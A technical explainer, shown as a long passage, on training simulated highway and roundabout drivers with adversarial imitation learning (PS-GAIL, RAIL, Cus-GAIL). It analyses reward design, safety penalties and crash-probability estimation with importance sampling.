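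In return, parameter sharing keeps the learning problem small. A central network driving 100 cars would need all their observations as input. At 51 numbers per car, as in the 2017 policy, it would have 5,100 inputs, plus 200 outputs for the accelerations and turn rates. Under parameter sharing, each car runs the same small network on its own observations, and every car's experience trains that network. The probability of the joint action is the product of the cars' separate probabilities. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer combined parameter sharing with TRPO in 2017, and PS-GAIL adds the discriminator.

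### The training loop

The policy is a recurrent network with 64 gated recurrent units. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Choose how many cars the policy will drive, according to a schedule that raises the number over time.
2. Start the simulator from a recorded frame and pick that many cars at random. Each is driven by the shared policy from its own observations for up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds, while the remaining cars replay their recordings.
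3. Score every observation and action of every learned car with the discriminator, and rescale the scores to get the surrogate rewards.
4. Pool the data from all the learned cars and update the policy with one TRPO step.
5. Update the discriminator on batches of 2,000 pairs, half from NGSIM and half from the policy's rollouts. It makes 40 passes for each policy update and also trains on rollouts from the last three rounds, which stabilizes it.

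The discriminator has a different objective from the one in 2017. It maximizes

W = average over human pairs of D(s, a) − average over policy pairs of D(s, a)

and the policy tries to make W small. D is no longer a probability and can be any number, with higher scores for more human-looking pairs. With the best possible D of limited steepness, W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution, on average, to turn it into the other.

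The advantage is easiest to see when two distributions don't overlap. Suppose people always drive exactly in the lane center and the policy always drives 1 m to the left. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind the 2017 objective is then at its maximum, log 2. If the policy improves to 10 cm off center, the divergence is still log 2 because the two positions never coincide, but the Wasserstein distance falls from 1 to 0.1. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted to avoid the "vanishing gradient" problem that a constant divergence causes, and they report that the Wasserstein version produced better policies.

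Without a limit on its slope, the discriminator could increase W indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. A gradient penalty prevents this by adding to the discriminator's loss when the slope of D with respect to its inputs departs from 1. Bhattacharyya and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 2.

The discriminator still scores each car separately, one moment at a time. Rahmani and colleagues say the key difference between multi-agent and single-agent adversarial imitation is the need to evaluate the cars' joint behavior, but PS-GAIL covers joint behavior only through each car's observations of its neighbors. Training is also often unstable, which *DecompGAIL* (2025) attributes to distracting interactions among those neighbors.

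Bhattacharyya and colleagues considered a recurrent discriminator, which could judge a stretch of driving, but kept the simpler network. If the recurrent discriminator gave a score at every step, it overfitted and gave large negative scores early in a sequence, even to cars that drove much like people. If it gave a single score at the end, training would have to determine which of 200 actions had earned it.

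The observations now include the car's own acceleration and turn rate, along with its time gap and time to collision with the car ahead. This change may have reduced the steering oscillation seen in 2017. If the car's current turn rate is +0.02 radians per second and the action is −0.02, the discriminator can detect the reversal from a single observation-action pair, which the 2017 discriminator could not do. However, acceleration and turn rate are close to the previous action, which Kuefler and colleagues had removed from the inputs because their policies relied on it too heavily. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not report turn-rate or jerk distributions, so their results don't show whether the oscillation went away.

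### A reward that averages zero

The training code rescales the scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one before passing them to TRPO. This changes the survival bonus that made the 2017 crash rates hard to interpret.

If three steps score 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding 10 to every score would give the same result, so this normalization removes any constant bonus per step. Some normalization of this kind is necessary with the Wasserstein objective, because adding a constant to D shifts both averages equally and leaves W unchanged. The discriminator's scores therefore have no natural zero, and without normalization the policy might accidentally receive a large bonus or penalty at each step.

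After this rescaling, the constant reward that kept Kostrikov and colleagues' one-legged robot upright would be zero at every step, and the robot would learn nothing from it. Likewise, a car that drove with average realism received a reward of about zero for staying in the simulation.

Even after rescaling, the reward can favor ending a rollout early or late. Suppose a crash removes a car that has been earning −0.5 per step with 100 steps to go. At a discount factor of 0.99, the car avoids 31.7 points of future penalties by crashing. A car earning +0.5 per step would lose the same amount. The reward would therefore favor crashing for the cars that drive worst, which are also the most likely to be near a crash. The 2018 description has rollouts of 200 steps and mentions no early ending, so this may not have happened. If the rollouts did run to the end, a crash reduced a car's return only through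 whatever low scores the discriminator gave it during and after the collision.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017), from the same research group, made the opposite choice and used a survival bonus in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*. They also trained with the Wasserstein objective but converted the score D into the reward log(1 + exp(D)), which is always positive, explicitly to discourage the policy from ending rollouts early.

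Fixing the variance at one also means that as the policy improves and the real differences between its scores shrink, rescaling stretches them back to the same size. A nearly human policy therefore receives updates as strong as a poor one does, and these are increasingly driven by noise in the discriminator. TRPO reduces the harm by limiting how far each update can change the policy.

### Adding ten cars at a time

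When many cars train together, each update to the shared policy changes how all of them drive, so each car's neighbors behave differently in every round. If all 100 cars started with an untrained policy, they would crash almost immediately and produce little training data that resembles traffic. PS-GAIL therefore uses a curriculum that starts with few cars driven by the policy and adds more as it improves.

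| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | 1,000 | 200 |
| Learned cars | 10 more every 200 updates | 100 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Observation-action pairs per update | 10,000 | 40,000 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.6% of an immediate one, so the policy learns mostly about the next few seconds. At 0.99 it counts for 37%, so trouble that a lane change causes much later begins to affect what the policy learns.

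The curriculum is only partly gradual. If training starts with 10 cars, the number rises to 50 by the end of the first phase and then jumps straight to 100.

Each batch also draws its many cars from few separate scenes. Late in the first phase, 50 cars driving for 200 steps produce 10,000 pairs, so a single stretch of traffic can fill a whole batch. In the second phase, two stretches with 100 cars are enough. A single-agent policy needs 50 full rollouts to fill a first-phase batch and 200 to fill a second-phase batch. If both scenes in a second-phase PS-GAIL batch are traffic jams, the update reflects only jams.

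### Results with 100 learned cars

Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained three PS-GAIL policies and three single-agent GAIL policies. They tested them in 10,000 rollouts of 20 seconds with 100 learned cars, and averaged the results. They published the results as charts, which show the following:

- PS-GAIL had lower trajectory errors in position, speed and distance from the lane center. The advantage grew with time, since the single-agent policies' errors accumulated quickly.
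- PS-GAIL cars collided less, spent less time off the road and braked hard less often.
- As the number of learned cars rose, the trajectory error of the single-agent policy grew rapidly and that of PS-GAIL much more slowly.

The change in error with the number of learned cars is the most direct evidence for the covariate shift explanation. The single-agent GAIL policy got worse as copies of it replaced the recorded human drivers, while the policy trained among copies of itself degraded less. If single-agent GAIL had simply produced a worse driver, it should have trailed by a similar margin at any number of learned cars.

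Some of the decline is unavoidable, even for a perfect model. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips et al., 2019), a follow-up to the PS-GAIL work, notes that two very similar scenes can look quite different after a few seconds because small differences compound. When only one car is learned, the replayed traffic keeps the scene close to the recording, but with 100 learned cars, one harmless early lane change can alter the rest of the scene, and every car then accumulates trajectory error. The chart can't distinguish this error from the error caused by unrealistic driving.

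The counts of crashes, road departures and hard braking don't have that problem, and the survival bonus doesn't distort them as it did in 2017. The group describes the same reward rescaling for all its models, so both kinds of policy trained without a constant bonus. This makes PS-GAIL's lower crash rate better evidence that the training method works than GAIL's lower crash rate relative to BC was. PS-GAIL policies still crashed, left the road and braked hard often enough that the group added explicit penalties a year later.

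The test also favored PS-GAIL because its last 200 updates took place with 100 learned cars, the same number as in the test, while single-agent GAIL had never driven in such conditions. The comparison is a fair way to show that practice in a group matters, but it doesn't show that adversarial training is the best way to provide it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't put BC or the rule-based driver in charge of 100 cars. BC would probably have done badly, since it also has covariate shift to deal with. The rule-based driver is the more important omission. IDM and MOBIL react to whatever car is nearby, so they should cope with a highway full of copies of themselves, and they rarely crash in such traffic, so PS-GAIL would have to beat them on realism.

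The test recordings probably overlapped with the training recordings. The group's instructions for *ngsim_env*, its released simulator code, describe a validation step that runs a trained policy on all the NGSIM sections. In the 2019 follow-up, the group trained on the first 15 minutes from US-101 and reserved the other 30 for testing. Overlap would inflate the results of both kinds of policy, so it matters less for comparing them than for estimating how well PS-GAIL would drive on another road.

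### The drift toward an average driver

Cars that share a policy can behave differently because they are in different situations, but they can't have different driving styles. Suppose one person likes to follow at 0.8 seconds and another at 2.4 seconds, and both are 1.6 seconds behind the car ahead. The first will close up and the second will drop back. A shared policy gets the same inputs in both cases, so it has to produce the same distribution of actions. Its recurrent units could hold a record of how the car has driven since the rollout began, but the policy has no input that identifies the driver.

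The 2019 follow-up proves a version of this under idealized conditions. If the recorded drivers differ but the learned drivers must share a policy, training converges to an average of the recorded drivers' occupancy distributions. In the example, that average would contain both short and long gaps, so a policy that matched it would follow closely for a while and then hang back, rather than behave like an average driver. The traffic would have a realistic spread of gaps overall, but no driver would tailgate consistently.

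Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested whether GAIL preserves individual styles, on a simulated oval racetrack. Instead of people, the demonstrators were cars driven by IDM and MOBIL, with settings for four styles:

| Style | Speed | Acceleration | Gap to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | High | High | Small |
| Passive | Low | Low | Large |
| Speeder | High | High | Large |
| Tailgating | Low | Low | Small |

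The researchers therefore knew every driver's true style. They trained the policy on 960 five-second demonstrations. In each test, a demonstrator drove first, and then the policy took over the car for 30 seconds. The researchers repeated this from 1,000 starting points and measured how far the policy's speed and position strayed from what the demonstrator would have done.

Plain GAIL, with a single learned car and no information about style, stayed close to the demonstrator's style for about ten seconds, then drifted toward what Kuefler and Kochenderfer call an average policy. They think the first ten seconds looked good because the car started at the demonstrator's speed and the imitation reward discouraged changing it. If so, GAIL never learned the styles. A ten-second test like the one in 2017 would have missed the drift almost entirely.

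The paper attributes the drift to adversarial training being "mode-seeking", meaning that it favors some common kinds of behavior over covering all of them. This doesn't quite fit, since a mode-seeking policy would settle on one of the four styles instead of something in between. The error curves don't distinguish these two outcomes, because a policy that always drove like the passive cars would also have large errors when it replaced an aggressive car.

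Plain failure also contributed to the errors. The test didn't stop when a car crashed or left the road, and Kuefler and Kochenderfer counted the share of time steps that each model spent in trouble:

| Model | Off the road | In collision | In reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Variational autoencoder | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

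Cars driven by GAIL went backward more than a sixth of the time. Averaging four driving styles would not produce this, so some of the lost speed that looks like drift toward the average must come from cars driving backward.

The other models in the table all represent driving style. InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, a style code, and trains it so that a second network can recover the code from the driving. It picks the code at random, so a car that a tailgater was driving may then be driven passively. Burn-InfoGAIL, which Kuefler and Kochenderfer proposed, infers the code from the demonstrator's last five seconds, and it had the lowest errors over the longest period. The variational autoencoder also infers style from those five seconds and kept an appropriate speed, but it learned without a simulator and spent three quarters of the time off the road.

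Even Burn-InfoGAIL identified the styles only loosely. It scored 0.38 on new demonstrations, on a scale where 0 means its codes matched the four true styles no better than chance and 1 means they matched perfectly. A classifier trained on the true labels scored 0.95, so five seconds of driving contained nearly all the information needed to identify the style. Real drivers have no such labels and don't fall neatly into four groups.

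The racetrack result shows how a driving style can disappear, but its drivers were artificial. Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*, looked for individual differences in NGSIM. They fitted IDM's parameters to each driver separately, then fitted one shared set to all the drivers at a site. The separate parameters predicted speeds significantly better in statistical tests. This evidence for individual differences is limited, because they measured the error on the same trajectories they had fitted, which favors separate parameters. Both versions also fitted poorly, so much of the variation in human driving comes from something other than fixed personal values for IDM's parameters.

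For safety testing, the loss of individual styles matters most at the extremes. Self-driving software has to cope with a driver who follows half a second behind for a whole minute, and a shared policy is unlikely to produce one. Rahmani and colleagues warn that multi-agent imitation more generally can produce traffic in which all the cars respond alike to the same situation. The 2019 follow-up kept the shared policy and lists its failure to capture different types of driving as a limitation. In their 2020 article, Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe both PS-GAIL and Burn-InfoGAIL, but they test the style codes only on the racetrack, not in a scene with 100 learned cars.

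## Adding penalties for crashes, off-road driving and hard braking (2019)

PS-GAIL made traffic with 100 learned cars steadier, but the cars still crashed, left the road and braked hard too often. The policy learned about such events only through the discriminator, which scores how unusual a moment looks, regardless of how dangerous it is. In 2019 Bhattacharyya and colleagues introduced reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL), which adds hand-written penalties to the surrogate reward when a car collides, drives off the road or brakes hard. RAIL keeps PS-GAIL's shared policy, Wasserstein discriminator and TRPO updates.

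### The binary and the smoothed penalty

Formally, RAIL starts from a ban. The designers put every situation-action pair they consider unacceptable into a set U, and look for the policy closest to the human recordings among those that never produce a pair in U. They then replace the ban with a price, which a policy update can handle like any other reward. The policy now tries to minimize

W + r × (how often its own pairs fall in U)

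where W is the Wasserstein objective from PS-GAIL and r is the penalty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried two versions. The binary penalty applies in full as soon as an event happens, while the smoothed penalty builds up beforehand for two of the three events.

| Event | Binary penalty | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | R when the distance to another vehicle is zero | Same as binary |
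| Off-road driving | R when the car is at least 0.1 m past the road edge | Rises from 0 to R over the last 0.5 m before the edge |
| Hard braking | R/2 at a deceleration of 3 m/s² or more | Rises from 0 to R/2 between 2 and 3 m/s² |

When a car triggers several penalties at once, only the largest applies. If it leaves the road and hits another car in the same step, its penalty is R, not 2R.

A car that is 0.2 m from the road edge and braking at 2.6 m/s² receives no binary penalty, because it is still on the road and below the hard-braking threshold. Under the smoothed penalty, with R = 1000, the car is 0.3 m into the 0.5 m margin, so its off-road penalty is 0.6 × 1000 = 600. Its braking penalty is 0.6 × 500 = 300, and only the larger of the two, 600, applies. (The paper's wording also allows a ramp that ends at the binary threshold, 0.1 m past the edge, which would make the off-road penalty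 500.) If the car brakes at 2.9 m/s² instead, the braking penalty rises to 450, but the car's penalty is still 600. Braking therefore adds nothing while another penalty is larger, which seems sensible, since slowing down is often the right response.

The smoothed penalty makes it easier to learn which earlier action led to a penalty. A car at 25 m/s that points one degree toward the shoulder takes a bit more than a second to cross the last half meter. The smoothed penalty grows over those roughly eleven steps, whereas the binary penalty is applied all at once after the car has left the road. The collision penalty has no smoothed version, so a car closing in on the one ahead receives no collision penalty until it hits it.

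The penalty applies at each step, so the total for an event depends on how long it lasts. One second of hard braking adds a penalty of 10 × R/2 = 5R. A crash adds R for every step in which the cars overlap. If the simulator lets a 4.5 m car pass through another at a relative speed of 5 m/s, the overlap lasts about 18 steps, for a total of 18R. But if the rollout ended at the crash, the penalty would be only R, the same as for two steps of hard braking, and a policy could lose less reward by crashing than by braking. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe 20-second simulations and mention no early ending, so it is more likely that rollouts continued after a crash.

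They tried values of R between 0 and 5000 and settled on 2000 for the binary penalty and 1000 for the smoothed one. Both are very large compared with the imitation reward. If RAIL kept PS-GAIL's rescaling of the discriminator scores to a variance of one and added the penalties afterwards, a car that scored one standard deviation above average at every step of a 200-step rollout would collect about 87 points, at a discount factor of 0.99. One step off the road would subtract 2000 points, so the penalty would work almost like the original ban.

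### What a ban removes from human driving

Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that training still converges under the ban if the networks can represent any function and the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. Under these conditions, the policy converges to the occupancy distribution with the smallest squared difference from the human one, among those the ban allows. They acknowledge that the conditions may not hold exactly in practice.

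If human drivers never do anything in U, the policy can still match the human distribution under the ban. If they sometimes do, the policy can't reproduce that part of their driving, however long it trains. The paper calls this a truncation effect and argues that it is normally harmless, since recorded vehicles don't drive off the road.

That argument works for leaving the road and for collisions, which are extremely rare in recorded traffic, but not for hard braking. People on these highways sometimes brake harder than 3 m/s², and the 2017 GAIL driver braked that hard less often than they did. RAIL penalizes every hard brake, including those a human driver would have made. Reducing hard braking therefore brings the simulated traffic closer to human driving only until it reaches the human rate. Any further reduction makes the simulated drivers too gentle.

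### Results with 100 cars

In the test, the learned policy controlled 100 cars for 20 seconds in US-101 traffic held out from training. For each setting, the researchers trained three policies and kept the one that did best over 10,000 rollouts in the training traffic. PS-GAIL was the only baseline. The search over R gave RAIL some advantage because it allowed many more attempts, although the final comparison used new traffic.

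The paper charts its results alongside the NGSIM values and describes the differences in words. It claims only that RAIL reduced the three penalized events relative to PS-GAIL, while on the other three measures it claims that RAIL came closer to human driving.

| Measure | Part of the penalty? | RAIL compared with PS-GAIL | Compared with human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Fewer | Closer, as the human rate is practically zero |
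| Off-road duration | Yes | Shorter, with a significant drop for the smoothed penalty | Closer, for the same reason |
| Hard braking | Yes | Less, with a significant drop for the smoothed penalty | Could be near or below; the paper claims only a reduction |
| Lane changes per vehicle | No | Improved | Closer to the human average |
| Time gap to the car ahead | No | Improved | Closer to the human average |
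| Speed distribution | No | Improved | Closer, including the most common speed |

The drop in the penalized events shows that the penalties worked, but it is weak evidence of good imitation, because almost any policy would crash less if it lost 2000 points for each step in a collision. The other three measures are better evidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call them "emergent" because nothing in the training specifies a number of lane changes or a time gap.

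Time gaps and lane changes are not fully independent of the penalties. A driver who wants to avoid both collisions and hard braking will leave more room, and a driver who stops swerving will make fewer accidental lane changes. The time gaps moved toward the human average, whereas they would probably have overshot it if the penalties had made the cars overcautious. This is the strongest sign in the experiment that the penalties did not distort normal driving much. However, the measure is an average per vehicle, so it would miss the loss of habitual tailgaters, which a shared policy tends to cause.

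RAIL also had lower trajectory errors than PS-GAIL in speed, position and distance from the lane center over the whole 20 seconds, and the smoothed version had the lowest. Some of this improvement probably comes from the learned cars' effects on one another, since preventing one crash improves the imitation scores of every car nearby. The penalties don't address the 2017 driver's steering oscillation, which doesn't cause it to crash or leave the road.

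### A roundabout where safety and imitation conflict

RAIL appears to achieve both safety and realism, but *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety for traffic simulation* (Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) found that the two can conflict. The study used recordings of a German roundabout, with 1,200 training scenes of up to 15 seconds and 128 new 15-second scenes for testing. One learned car drove at a time, following a fixed path. It decided only how far to advance at each step, so it could crash but could not leave the road.

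They compared two kinds of reward. The first came from a GAIL discriminator, in the neutral form log D − log(1 − D), which has no built-in survival bonus. The second was hand-written, with −2 for a collision and a speed bonus that reached its maximum of 0.1 at 50 km/h. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO that also limits the size of each update.

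One combined version averaged the two rewards, which is close to what RAIL does. Another, called MOPPO, computed a separate policy update for each objective. It removed from each update any component that worked against the other, then added the two updates.

The table gives the learned car's average distance from the recorded human's position and the share of scenes in which it collided. The other cars either replayed their recordings or reacted according to an extended IDM.

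| Training | Error at 5 s | Error at 15 s | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 7.57 m | 13.16 m | 86% | 82% |
| Hand-written reward only | 3.74 m | 8.13 m | 17% | 40% |
| GAIL | 2.94 m | 4.66 m | 40% | 78% |
| GAIL and hand-written reward, averaged | 2.17 m | 6.11 m | 32% | 77% |
| MOPPO | 2.45 m | 4.60 m | 28% | 66% |
| MOPPO, trained in both kinds of traffic | 2.25 m | 4.65 m | 10% | 32% |

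The trade-off is clearest between GAIL and the policy with only the hand-written reward. GAIL stayed much closer to the human but crashed more than twice as often in replayed traffic. Averaging the two rewards cut GAIL's collisions from 40% to 32%, a difference of about ten scenes, but increased the error at 15 seconds by almost a third. The penalty had a larger effect on collisions in front of the learned car, cutting them from 30% to 10%. These collisions are more likely to be the learned car's own fault.

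The difference from RAIL probably has several causes, and the speed bonus looks like the most important. RAIL penalizes only things that people rarely do, so most human driving incurs no penalty. Koeberle and colleagues reward a car at every step for going faster, up to a speed that few people would choose on a roundabout, so their reward conflicts with imitation even when no collision is near. They also gave the two rewards equal weight, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues searched for the penalty size that worked best. Such a search can find a setting where the trade-off is small.

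A small difference in caution also leads to a larger position error on a roundabout than on a highway. A highway car that leaves a slightly longer gap ends up a few meters from its recorded position, but a roundabout driver who waits for the next gap instead of taking the current one can be a car length or more behind within seconds. And when only one car is learned and the rest are replayed, a crash that the penalty prevents does not improve any other car's trajectory, unlike in RAIL's scenes with 100 learned cars.

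The last row of the table shows that the trade-off is not inevitable. When MOPPO trained on every scene twice, once with replayed cars and once with reactive ones, it matched GAIL's error at 15 seconds and crashed a quarter as often in replayed traffic. It isn't clear how much of this comes from MOPPO's handling of conflicting updates, because Koeberle and colleagues did not train GAIL or the averaged version on the same mixture. When both policies were trained only on replayed traffic, MOPPO collided in 28% of scenes and simple averaging in 32%, a difference of about five scenes out of 128. MOPPO also had about twice as many frontal collisions. Its lower error at 15 seconds is better evidence for the method.

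The last column also shows that a policy trained with penalties can still crash much more often among unfamiliar cars. The policy with only the hand-written reward crashed in 17% of scenes among replayed cars and in 40% among reactive ones. GAIL's crash rate rose from 40% to 78%. Their skill transferred poorly to unfamiliar neighbors, as single-agent GAIL's did when it drove among copies of itself. RAIL avoids part of this problem by training and testing with 100 copies of the same policy, but a self-driving car under test would still be unfamiliar to those copies.

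Developers of driving software later adopted the combination of imitation and a hand-written reward. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* applied it, with a simple reward, to over 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. According to Bitzer's *Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2025), it was still unclear how much such a reward reduces other kinds of realism.

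### Letting a network adjust the rules

Penalties discourage bad driving, but the network can still produce it. In *Combining Model-Based Controllers and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Traffic Simulation* (2022), Chen, Ji and colleagues instead had the network output settings for a rule-based driver, which computes the acceleration and steering.

The network takes as input the positions, speeds, accelerations and lane distances of the car and up to eight neighbors. It outputs nine settings, called driver traits. Six belong to IDM: the minimum gap, the time headway, the acceleration and deceleration limits, the desired speed, and the exponent that controls how acceleration fades near that speed. The other three belong to a steering controller: the target lane and two gains, which set how strongly the car corrects its position and heading. The network updates the settings as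 the traffic changes, with some random variation. Chen and colleagues trained it with GAIL, a shared policy, penalties like RAIL's, and a curriculum that gradually increased the number of cars it controlled.

Changing only the headway setting can turn IDM from a cautious driver into an aggressive one. For example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at the same speed, with a desired speed of 35 m/s, a minimum gap of 2 m, an acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s² and an exponent of 4. With a headway of 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is 47 m and the car brakes at about 3 m/s². With a headway of 0.5 seconds, the desired gap is 17 m and the car speeds up slightly, at 0.2 m/s². The safety of IDM therefore depends on the settings the network picks.

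Chen and colleagues tested their driver on highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. They used 40 scenes, half of them with lane changes, and compared the driver with RAIL and with three versions of IDM whose settings stayed fixed during a drive.

| Driver | Share of frames off the road | Collisions per simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| Network that sets the rules | 0% | 2.3% |
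| IDM, default settings | 0% | 1.3% |
| IDM, settings fitted by least squares | 0% | 7.1% |
| IDM, settings estimated with a particle filter | 0% | 2.6% |

The zeros in the off-road column come from the steering controller, which always aims for the center of a lane. Staying on the road is still useful to anyone who needs a simulator that keeps running. But people wander within their lanes, and the comparison doesn't measure lane position, so it doesn't show whether this steering is realistic.

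The collision rates again show the conflict between safety and realism. The default IDM crashed least because it keeps a generous headway. IDM with settings fitted to human driving by least squares crashed most, more often than RAIL. A likely reason is that people keep short gaps safely by watching the traffic several cars ahead, whereas IDM reacts only to the car directly in front. The network's 2.3% collision rate is a compromise, as Chen and colleagues say. Some of those collisions may happen during lane changes, because the network picks a target lane and the steering controller has no safety criterion like MOBIL's to check whether that lane is free.

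The new driver had the lowest speed error over the 85 frames compared (3.4 seconds at highD's 25 frames per second), and its position error was about the same as RAIL's. The recorded speeds cluster around 24, 34 and 39 m/s. RAIL largely missed this pattern, producing a nearly flat distribution with a slight peak at 35.5 m/s. The new driver's speeds peaked at 23, 29.5, 32.5 and 39 m/s, and the particle-filter IDM's at 22.5, 31, 34 and 39.5 m/s. Chen and colleagues judge their own distribution closer to the human one, but the new driver's peaks are not clearly closer to the recorded ones than the IDM's.

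RAIL's 17.4% is somewhat suspect, because RAIL's penalty is designed to prevent off-road driving and did reduce it in the 2019 experiment. Chen and colleagues had to apply RAIL to a different country's highways, and a version whose penalty size or training schedule did not suit the new data could do much worse than the original. The result is good evidence that a learned steering policy can fail badly on new data in a way that a lane-keeping controller can't, but it is weaker evidence about how well RAIL can do.

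### Overriding the policy in unfamiliar situations

Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and intervene while the car is driving. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) include such a mechanism in Cus-GAIL, their method in *Customized Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Driving Behavior Modeling in Traffic Simulation*. They reason that recordings contain almost no collisions, so a car about to crash must be in a situation very unlike the recorded ones.

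To detect this, they train a second policy by behavioral cloning and run it alongside the GAIL policy. At every step, both policies propose an action. If the proposals differ a lot, the mechanism treats the situation as unfamiliar, looks up a more similar one in a library of stored states, and uses the action paired with it.

However, behavioral cloning is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, so a large disagreement may mean that the cloned policy is wrong and the GAIL policy, which was trained in the simulator, is right. If both policies choose the same bad action, the mechanism has no effect. A library drawn from ordinary traffic would also hold few examples of how to escape a crash, because near-crashes are rare.

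Zhu and colleagues collected 2.4 hours of drone video over two road segments, trained on one and tested on the other. The average car spent 65.2% of its time in a collision with behavioral cloning, 22.7% with GAIL, 25.1% with PS-GAIL and 8.8% with Cus-GAIL. Even the lowest of these rates is far too high for safety testing. Cus-GAIL also came closest to the recorded time headway, with 2.47 seconds against 2.22 in the recordings, and its traffic was 12% too fast on average, compared with 37% for PS-GAIL.

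The collision-avoidance mechanism may have contributed nothing to this improvement. Zhu and colleagues added Cus-GAIL's three other components to GAIL one after another. Sorting drivers into conservative, normal and aggressive types reduced the collision figure from 22.7% to 12.1%. Giving the policy separate branches for different road types and traffic signs reduced it to 8.6%. Extra synthetic examples of rare behavior raised it slightly, to 8.8%, the final result. The paper doesn't compare results with and without the collision-avoidance mechanism, so its claim that the mechanism "markedly improves the reliability" of the simulation is untested.

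RAIL uses penalties to reduce unwanted behavior in the simulation, whereas Zhu and colleagues added synthetic examples of it. They turned 22 recorded cases of running a red light into 1,420, and 144 cases of driving into a restricted area into 1,280, because a few rule-breakers affect everyone around them. With these examples, the average speed fell from 18% to 12% too high and the time headway moved closer to the recorded one, but collisions rose by 0.2 points. The improvement was measured on only one test road, and the policy may now break rules more often than real drivers do, since the synthetic cases of red-light running outnumber the real ones by about 65 to 1.

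## Estimating crash probability with learned drivers (2018)

Developers of a self-driving system want to know how often it would crash among human drivers. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tried to estimate this with GAIL drivers trained on NGSIM. Their method simulates dangerous runs more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate for this, which can save a lot of computing. The result is a crash probability for traffic made up of learned drivers, so it applies to real roads only if those drivers get into rare dangerous situations about as often as people do.

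### The tested systems and the danger measure

Six cars drive along about 2 km of I-80 in a photorealistic simulator. Learned drivers control five of them, and the system under test controls the sixth. Starting positions and headings are random, and starting speeds are between 10 and 20 m/s.

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two research networks, one that drives mainly from simulated laser-scanner readings and one that steers from rendered camera images and uses the laser readings only for the throttle. The method treats both as black boxes, so it needs no access to their code.

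The method scores each run by its smallest time to collision. Time to collision is how long the center of the tested car would take to reach the edge of another vehicle if both kept their speed and heading. A run counts as dangerous if its score falls below a threshold, which was between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds in the published estimates.

That isn't the same as a crash. The center of a 4.5 m car is 2.25 m behind its front bumper, so when the car hits the one ahead at a closing speed of 5 m/s, the time to collision measured from its center is still 0.45 seconds. The simulator stops at the crash, before the time can fall further, so this run would not count as dangerous. The videos that O'Kelly and colleagues released include crashes at 0.23, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56 seconds, and a run at 0.23 seconds with no crash. They report that sideswipes are frequent among the lowest values. The published probabilities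 therefore describe a certain kind of close encounter, and the crash rate could be quite different.

### From one trained network to a distribution over drivers

O'Kelly and colleagues used model-based GAIL (MGAIL), which trains a network to predict the next situation from the current situation and action. Ordinary GAIL treats the simulator as a black box, but MGAIL can use this forward model to calculate how a small change in a policy weight would alter the steering, the car's position a moment later, and then the discriminator's score. This makes the reward differentiable through the whole rollout, so training can follow its gradient directly. The gradients are only as accurate as the forward model's predictions, but training is more efficient, which helps when researchers need to train many drivers.

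A single policy gives only one kind of driver, so the researchers trained an ensemble of policies and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the weights of the networks' last layer. That layer has 404 weights, connecting 100 units and a constant to four outputs (the mean and spread of the throttle and of the steering). A full covariance matrix for 404 weights has 81,810 distinct entries, far more than a modest ensemble can determine, so they used the graphical lasso, a method that assumes most pairs of weights are not directly related. The simulator can then draw a new set of weights, and so a new driver, for every run.

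In the paper's notation, each run has a single set of 404 weights, so all five surrounding cars apparently use the same driver model. If so, drawing aggressive weights makes all five cars aggressive, and the simulation can't place one tailgater among four cautious drivers.

The spread of the bell curve is also ambiguous. Networks trained on the same recordings differ partly because training is random, and those differences reflect uncertainty about the model rather than variety among people. If one draw in 1,000 produces a broken driver that causes a dangerous event in 1% of its runs, that alone adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 to the estimate, about the size of the smallest probabilities in the paper.

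### Counting rare events by brute force

The plain way to estimate a probability is to simulate many runs and count the dangerous ones, which is called naive Monte Carlo. With N runs and a true probability p, the relative error is about

√((1 − p) / (N × p))

If a dangerous event occurs in 1 in 100,000 runs (p = 0.00001), estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about N = 1 / (0.00001 × 0.1²) = 10 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 dangerous events, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 through chance.

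At 15 m/s, one run takes a little over two minutes of driving, so 10 million runs take about 40 years. O'Kelly and colleagues report simulation up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, which would cut this to about 16 months on one processor. Rendering camera images makes the simulation roughly 15 times slower.

### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution, in which dangerous ones are more common. To compensate, it weights each run by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. If every dangerous run becomes 1,000 times as likely, each gets a weight of 0.001. In 10,000 runs, about 100 would be dangerous, and the estimate would be 100 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000, as before. Plain sampling would need 10 million runs for the same precision.

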